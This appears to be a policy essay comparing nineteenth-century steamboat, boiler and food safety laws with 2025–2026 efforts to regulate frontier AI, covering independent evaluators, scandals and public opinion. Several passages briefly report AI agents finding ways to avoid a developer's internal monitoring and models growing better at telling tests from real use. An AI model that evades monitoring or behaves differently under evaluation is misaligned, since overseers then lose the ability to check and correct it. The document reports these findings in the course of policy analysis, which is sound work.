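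METR, a Californian non-profit, measures how well AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own. Donations provide most of its funding, and it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models. Apollo Research, a British group that looks for signs that models deceive their users, was first funded by charitable grants and has also done paid work for developers.

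In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreements are with METR, Apollo, the non-profit Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models and has Anthropic as an investor. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

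METR had already shown what such access could reveal. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest.

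That improved safety, and nobody outside the company could have found the fault. But a company that gives an evaluator access can later refuse it. The Franklin Institute did not have this problem, because it had its own boilers to burst. Evaluators can buy access to a released model, but they need the developer's consent to study one kept for internal use.

### Looking for a *Moselle*

The AI scandals with visible victims have produced laws most quickly. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

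Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* reports answers to open-ended survey questions. Respondents' opinions of Grok in general depended mostly on what they already thought of Musk. Grok's images drew the most strongly negative responses in the survey, and the anger crossed the usual political lines.

In January 2026 the US Senate passed, without objection, a bill to let victims of such images sue the people who made them. The European Union went further and banned "nudification" apps from December 2, 2026, in the same amendment that postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Legislators had seen the harm from the apps, while most of the harms the postponed rules address were still hypothetical.

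Chatbots also became a political issue after teenagers who had confided in them killed themselves. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death, and in September they and other parents testified to a Senate subcommittee. That autumn California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. The deaths were not a partisan issue, and they led to a specific precaution, as the *Moselle* explosion had.

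Neither scandal involved the dangers that frontier AI laws address. An incident that Anthropic detected in September 2025 came closer. In November the company reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few attempts succeeded. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Amodei to testify, but Congress passed no frontier AI law in response. The attacks left no damage that the public could see, and most of what people knew about them came from Anthropic.

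Outlets with opposed audiences have published similar findings about how people see AI. Fox News reported the 8-in-10 preference for caution under its own name. The Washington Times (2026), a conservative paper, reported an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which 57 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34 percent thought the opposite. It could reprint a mainstream network's numbers because they embarrassed neither side, as was also true of boiler explosions. An incident that implicates Musk or the Trump administration would be a harder test of whether opposed outlets publish similar findings.

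Warnings alone seem to move opinion less than scandals do. Quinnipiac asked three times whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55 percent, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Those months included the Grok images, the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and heavy news coverage of jobs and data centres. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies backed a slowdown and warnings about rogue AI agents filled the news, but the share was 53 percent when Quinnipiac asked again.

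## What the cases have in common and where AI differs

The table compares six attempts to make a technology safe by law. Each count of years starts at the first official or organised alarm, and choosing that date takes some judgment. For steamboats the count starts in 1824, when the House first considered a law. Philadelphia's city council had looked into explosions around 1817, according to a paper by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), and starting there would add about seven years. The last column gives the results of the four tests in order: whether a law passed, whether its content was sound, whether anyone enforced it, and whether harm fell.

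| Case | What people agreed on | Disaster | Coalition | Expert body | News channel | Years from alarm to working law | Four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboats, 1838 | Inspecting boats, punishing careless crews | *Oronoko*, *Moselle* | Whigs and two Democratic presidents | Franklin Institute, mostly ignored | Party papers, exchange papers | No working law | Yes; no; barely; no |
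| US steamboats, 1852 | Pressure test, licences, salaried inspectors | *Redstone*, *Henry Clay* and others | Engineers, western owners, inventors, passengers | Franklin Institute | Party papers, exchange papers, *Scientific American* | 29 (1824–1853) | Yes; mostly; mostly; yes |
| French boilers, 1823 | Standards that let boilers stay in cities | None in France | None; a compromise between makers and neighbours | Academy of Sciences | Paris papers reporting foreign explosions | 1 (1822–1823) | Yes; mostly; partly; unclear |
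| British land boilers, 1882 | Official inquiries after explosions | Batley, and hundreds before it | Boiler owners and trade unions | Owners' and insurers' engineers | Technical and local papers | 85 (1817–1902, the first rules) | Yes; no; loosely; unclear |
| US food and drugs, 1906 | Honest labels | Chicago meat scandal | State chemists, women's clubs, temperance campaigners, some manufacturers | Wiley's chemistry bureau | National magazines | 27 (1879–1906) | Yes; partly; food more than medicines; unclear |
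| US frontier AI, 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports | None of the kind the laws address | Safety groups, some AI companies | Governor Newsom's expert group | Rival national outlets, company reports | 2 (2023–2025), in California only | Yes, in two states; disputed; too early; too early |

France took one year to regulate without having had an explosion of its own, while Britain took 85 years despite having hundreds. Every case had experts and a press that carried at least some of the news, so their presence cannot explain the difference. A shared media reality cannot explain it either, since Parisian newspapers took sides over gas lighting much as American ones took sides over almost everything.

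### Do disasters make laws?

Thomas Birkland, the political scientist who did most to develop the idea of a focusing event, argues that a sudden, rare disaster helps people who want a law because the public and officials learn of it at the same time. He compared American disasters and found that earthquakes led to more policy than hurricanes, partly because scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes. The *Moselle* fits his account, since a stalled bill became law 73 days after the explosion.

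Timing alone is weak evidence, though. There were sixteen boiler explosions on the western rivers in 1852, about one every 23 days, so a law passed on any date that year would have come a few weeks after an explosion.

A harder objection is that people identify the focusing event only after the law has passed. Bartrip describes an explosion at a Halifax mill in 1851 that killed 10 of its 34 workers, and another in 1862 that killed 29. Parliament passed nothing on factory boilers for another twenty years. The *Sultana* killed about 1,500 people, and Congress took six years to rewrite the steamboat law. If the *Henry Clay* counts as a focusing event and these do not, "focusing event" is only a label for disasters that a law happened to follow.

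Birkland's point about organised groups partly answers this. American steamboat engineers had a bill ready in 1852, while in Britain in 1862 nobody with influence consistently wanted one. This suggests that a disaster mostly affects when a legislature passes a law that somebody has already drafted.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained regulation mainly through interests. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which he published in 1983 while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition agency, takes its name from laws against selling alcohol. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drink was evil, and bootleggers supported them because they earned more when legal sellers had to close (Independent Institute review). Yandle thought industry and labour wanted "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses"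 (quoted in Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day*, 2025), while the public believed that the rules existed for its benefit.

In several of the cases, public and private interests favoured the same regulation. Steamboat engineers wanted safer boilers and fewer cheap competitors. Temperance campaigners and distillers of straight whiskey both backed the food law. In Britain, boiler owners and trade unions supported the same weak Act. The French rules are an exception, because manufacturers and their wealthy neighbours were in dispute when the government imposed a settlement.

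In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude". Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* raises the strongest objection, that voters do not appear in the 1983 article although they are the most important group that anger moves. The history of the food law supports this objection. Senators from straight-whiskey states favoured the bill in both 1903 and 1906, so the whiskey interest cannot explain why the Senate changed its mind. The difference by 1906 was that magazines had told voters what was in their medicines.

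The theory also does not help us judge whether a rule is good. Leveson writes that James Watt opposed high-pressure steam as too dangerous, while Richard Trevithick, who built high-pressure engines, complained that Watt and his partner were spreading false accounts of an explosion in newspapers and private letters. Watt sold low-pressure engines and stood to gain from the alarm, but he was right about the danger. Likewise, David Sacks's charge that Anthropic's proposals amount to regulatory capture does not settle whether the danger is real.

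### One rule, many reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who disagree about principles can often still agree on how to settle a particular question. He calls these *incompletely theorized agreements*. For example, some people want to protect endangered species for the animals' own sake and others because a rare plant might yield a medicine, but both groups can support the same law.

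Agreement on why boilers exploded was neither necessary for agreeing on a remedy nor enough to produce one. Under the US Steamboat Act of 1852, people with rival theories of explosions could all accept a test of the boiler's strength. In Britain in 1870, witnesses before MPs agreed on the causes but could not agree on a remedy.

Such agreements give no guidance when circumstances change. Congress required fusible alloy on boilers without deciding what it was for, which led to years of quarrelling over the Evans safety guard. The legislators who accepted California's threshold of 10^26 operations could face a similar quarrel. Some may have been thinking of terrorists and others of systems that escape control. If much smaller models become dangerous in only one of these ways, the two groups will want different amendments.

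Sunstein sees some virtue in this openness, because people can revise an answer without giving up a principle. But someone needs the power to revise it. The 1852 Act let nine supervisors write rules and change them as they learned, while the 1838 Act gave nobody that power.

### Inspectors who ask for more

The historian Oliver MacDonagh thought that officials of this kind drove much of the growth of government. In *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government* (1958), he proposed a pattern drawn from British laws protecting emigrants at sea. The public discovers an evil it finds intolerable, and Parliament passes a law that does not work. Parliament then appoints inspectors, whose reports show why the law fails and lead to stronger laws and wider powers for the inspectors. To show how new this was, MacDonagh cited the legal scholar John Willis, who wrote that the common law "waits for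 you to commit the sin and then pounces", whereas an inspector arrives beforehand.

American steamboats follow the pattern closely. The Act of 1838 failed, Congress appointed proper inspectors in 1852, and their supervisors began asking for a stronger law in 1853. It passed eighteen years later. France instead reduced its oversight in 1865, when the government ended the mining engineers' yearly visits.

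MacDonagh's critics attacked his starting point. Jenifer Hart objected that nobody can test whether a situation is intolerable, because anything people put up with is by definition tolerable. Gowan's *The Origins of the Administrative Elite* says she made a "vitriolic attack" on what she called the Tory school of administrative history. Parris (1960), in a reply to MacDonagh, accused him of overlooking the unconscious influence of ideas. But the critics did not dispute the importance of inspectors. *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* (1982) cites Parris's view that inspectors did much to shape new laws, including those that extended their own authority.

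Bartrip tested MacDonagh's pattern on British factory boilers and found that it explained little. Deaths more than tripled between the 1840s and the 1860s without leading to the appointment of inspectors. He argues that pressure for state inspection came from the failure of the courts. In *Priestley v. Fowler* (1837), the first recorded High Court case in which an employee sued his employer over an injury at work, the judge rejected the claim because such claims would burden employers. Juries could once fine the owner of a machine that killed someone, but an inspector knew of a fatal boiler explosion that brought a fine of only £10.

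If MacDonagh is right about inspectors, the light AI laws of 2025 could matter more than their contents suggest, because officials in California and New York will learn from the incident reports and may ask for stronger laws. But officials under the British Act of 1882 came only after a boiler had burst, and they drew few general lessons. Steamboat inspectors went aboard every year, whereas California's officials will mostly read what companies send them, so their position is closer to that of the British officials.

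### The failures that nobody studies

All this evidence comes from cases that somebody thought worth writing about. Bartrip repeats the historian Richard Tompson's complaint that scholars concentrate on successful reforms and neglect the failures, which might reveal more about a society. A historian who studied only famous safety laws could not tell whether divided publics manage to regulate a dangerous technology nine times in ten or one time in ten.

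Thomas Bailey counted the food and drug bills that failed as well as those that passed, and only about 4 percent became law. This figure understates the reformers' success because many bills repeated earlier ones, but it shows how much a record of only the successful bills leaves out.

Americans read about boilers on land and on steamboats in the same sort of newspapers, and the boilers burst in the same way. Yet Congress never passed a law for factory boilers like its 1852 steamboat law, and by Leveson's figures boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States in 1905, against 14 in Britain. Congress also left the quarrel over abolitionist mail unsettled in 1836 but passed a steamboat law two years later, when the electorate was mostly the same. Since the public was much the same in each comparison, the subject must be the main reason the outcomes differed. Steamboats crossed state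 lines, carried voters of both parties and did not force anyone to take a position on slavery.

The steamboat law shows that a public without shared news can agree on a technical rule, but one case is not enough to tell how often such a public will agree.

### Steam engines, software and red flags

Leveson's *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* first appeared in 1992, long before today's AI. She argued that engineers were putting software in charge of dangerous machines before they understood how it failed, just as earlier engineers had adopted high-pressure steam before they understood why boilers exploded. Boilers had lagged behind engines, and safety devices had disappointed because of that ignorance. Her computing example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers replaced the usual hardware safety locks with software. It gave patients massive overdoses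 in seven accidents between 1985 and 1987, and the company then put hardware locks back.

Leveson's engineering parallel is persuasive, but the history is weaker in places. Leveson writes that Britain finally enforced high standards late in the century and that explosions then fell dramatically. But Parliament required only inquiries in 1882, and deaths had been falling since about 1870. Bartrip's possible reasons for the decline include stronger steel, private inspection and better medical care. Leveson also relies on raw totals, such as the patent commissioner's count of 233 American steamboat explosions and 2,562 deaths from 1816 to 1848. These totals don't show the fall in risk per mile that Langlois and colleagues found.

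*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, compares the steamboat and food laws directly with California's SB 1047. Its best argument is about the bill's double threshold, which limited it to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The note cites a projection that the cost of training a model with that many operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At that rate, about 28 percent a year, the cost would drop below $100 million in less than two years, and the bill would no longer cover such a model.

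Its steamboat history is less reliable. It lists the Act of 1852 among efforts that "failed to prevent harms", although the best estimate is that the Act cut the explosion rate by about 65 percent. It presents the Act as a hasty response to the *Henry Clay*, but senators had drafted many of the provisions by 1840. It also claims that licensed pilots could then run their boats more or less as they liked, but the supervisors set rules for pilots, and inspectors suspended those who broke them.

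The note's reasoning also has a problem. It compares SB 1047 to the Act of 1838 because the bill left technical details for an agency to settle later, but it also recommends that AI rules be flexible and regularly revised, which is usually an agency's job. The trouble in 1838 was that Congress left the details to individual inspectors whom owners paid. The 1852 law left many details to the supervisors, and it worked.

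The note's other warning is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and set a speed limit of two miles an hour in towns. Parliament repealed the flag rule in 1896, and commentators have blamed the Act for Britain's late start in making cars. People remember the Act because it looks absurd, so it is as much a selected case as the successful laws are. Fressoz judges that France's less familiar boiler rules probably did not hold back innovation, and credits them with drawing leading physicists into the study of steam.

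*History's message about regulating AI*, an essay from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, advises governments to "focus on the technology's effects rather than chase broad-based fears". That is good advice if it means naming a specific danger, such as a burst boiler. But waiting until the technology has done harm would resemble the Act of 1838, which relied heavily on punishing crews and suing owners after people had died.

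### Deaths that everyone could see

Editors of both parties had to report the wreck of the *Moselle*. Some harms from AI, such as the sexualised images that Grok produced, are as easy to grasp as that wreck. The dangers that laws on frontier AI address are harder to see. Most of what the public knows about the hackers who used Claude came from Anthropic, and a reader who distrusts the company has little other evidence.

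An exact death count matters less. Congress never had one for the *Moselle*, and Bartrip notes that Parliament passed its first safety laws for mines and textile mills without knowing clearly how many people were dying in them. But the deaths were not in doubt. Compulsory incident reports could supply some of the missing evidence about AI, if people outside the reporting company can check them.

### Learning from repetition

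Steamboats exploded often enough that engineers could compare the accidents and Congress could correct its mistakes. Leveson wrote that this might not be possible with computers, because some of the systems they control could do such damage that "even a few accidents may be disastrous". If the people who fear extinction from AI are right, no one would survive the worst accident to learn from it.

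Even a survivable disaster would be hard to learn from if it were rare. Suppose a kind of catastrophe happens on average once in twenty years. The chance of a decade without one is

e^(−10/20) ≈ 0.61,

so a law that did nothing at all would still have a 61 percent chance of looking like a success after ten years. The steamboat inspectors could see a change in their first year.

One reply is that catastrophes usually have smaller counterparts. A model that evades a company's monitoring in a test harms nobody but reveals a weakness, and researchers can provoke such failures on purpose, as the Franklin Institute did when it burst boilers in a quarry. This is sound, but only up to a point. The Institute also found that its small laboratory boilers were poor guides to the strength of large ones, and it had to build bigger ones. An AI company can run the equivalent full-scale test only on the model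 it is worried about, so it has to build that model first.

### France without a disaster

France shows that a government can act on a technology before it has killed anyone at home. Fressoz thinks the country's backwardness helped, because few owners yet had anything to lose. Frontier AI is similar in that only a handful of companies build the models.

Gas lighting is a better measure of what early rules achieved. In 1820 one London gasworks stored gas in huge sacks and another in old beer barrels. Fressoz found that the first installations in Paris were far safer, although Britain had a twenty-year head start, cheaper materials and more skilled workers. London set up a board to oversee its gasworks in 1872, seven years after an exploding tank killed twelve people there.

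The example has limits as a guide to Washington. The French could read about explosions abroad, while no country has yet had an AI catastrophe. The king could also issue the rules without a legislative vote. And the rules made the technology legitimate as well as safer, which Americans who want to stop frontier AI might not welcome.

### The missing pressure test

The central requirement of the 1852 Act was the hydrostatic test, in which an inspector filled a boiler with water under pressure. The test was cheap, and it worked because water strains the iron much as steam does, a boiler that fails under cold water hurts nobody, and a boiler performs the same whether or not an inspector is present.

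No test of an AI model has all these advantages. Testers can ask a model to help make a weapon or watch how it behaves when it seems to be unobserved, but a good result may mean only that they did not ask the right question. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models were getting better at telling a test from real use. Leveson recommended keeping software simple. She praised a Canadian nuclear shutdown system of about 6,000 lines of code, which engineers could verify in detail, and criticised a British one of 100,000 lines, which they could not. Nobody writes a frontier model line by line, so her advice cannot apply to the model itself, but it could apply to the equipment around it, such as a simple, separate mechanism for cutting off its access to other computers.

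A boiler could also pass the pressure test and burst later in the year, so the difference is smaller than it seems. The Act combined several imperfect precautions, including engineers' licences, surprise visits, stamped iron and a minimum water level. Congress could likewise require several checks on AI companies, such as outside audits, monitoring of training and protection for employees who report problems. French enginemen wanted a protection similar to the last one. One who worked on a steamboat said captains had ordered him to do things he knew were dangerous, and he thought an engineman should have the right to refuse.

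AI evaluations may be more like the Evans safety guard than the pressure test. The guard was based on a real principle, but nobody could make it accurate enough, and requiring it by law set the Treasury against the people who had to use it. A law that made a company's licence depend on one AI test could create the same kind of conflict.

### Owners who gained

Western steamboat owners had reason to want inspection because it made passengers less afraid and forced careless rivals to hire trained engineers. AI companies that already publish safety plans have a similar reason to want disclosure laws, which bind their rivals too. Watt's position shows another reason for common rules. Leveson quotes historians who note that if he and his partner refused to build high-pressure engines, other engineers, most of them poorly trained, would take the risk instead.

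The comparison is weaker on the customers' side. A steamboat passenger who feared an explosion could take another boat or stay at home, and the owner lost the fare. Most people whom a frontier model might harm would not be its customers, so they could not avoid the danger by refusing to buy. They are closer to the workers and children who died near British factory boilers, whose deaths cost the owners very little. The precautions that owners and insurers took there delayed a law but did not protect everyone.

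### Rivals abroad

Opponents of AI rules can argue that regulation would let China take the lead, and polls suggest that this argument persuades people. Americans who opposed steamboat inspection in 1852 had no equivalent argument, because no foreign fleet competed for passengers on the Mississippi.

France again shows that fear of falling behind a rival can give a government a reason to raise standards as well as a reason to drop them. In the 1820s the French government wanted to catch up with Britain, and Fressoz describes the standards as partly an attempt to "perfect" British machines and outdo Britain where it was strongest. By the 1860s a trade agreement was exposing French industrialists to British competition, and they were blaming the same standards for France's slower growth. The government abolished the main rule in 1865.
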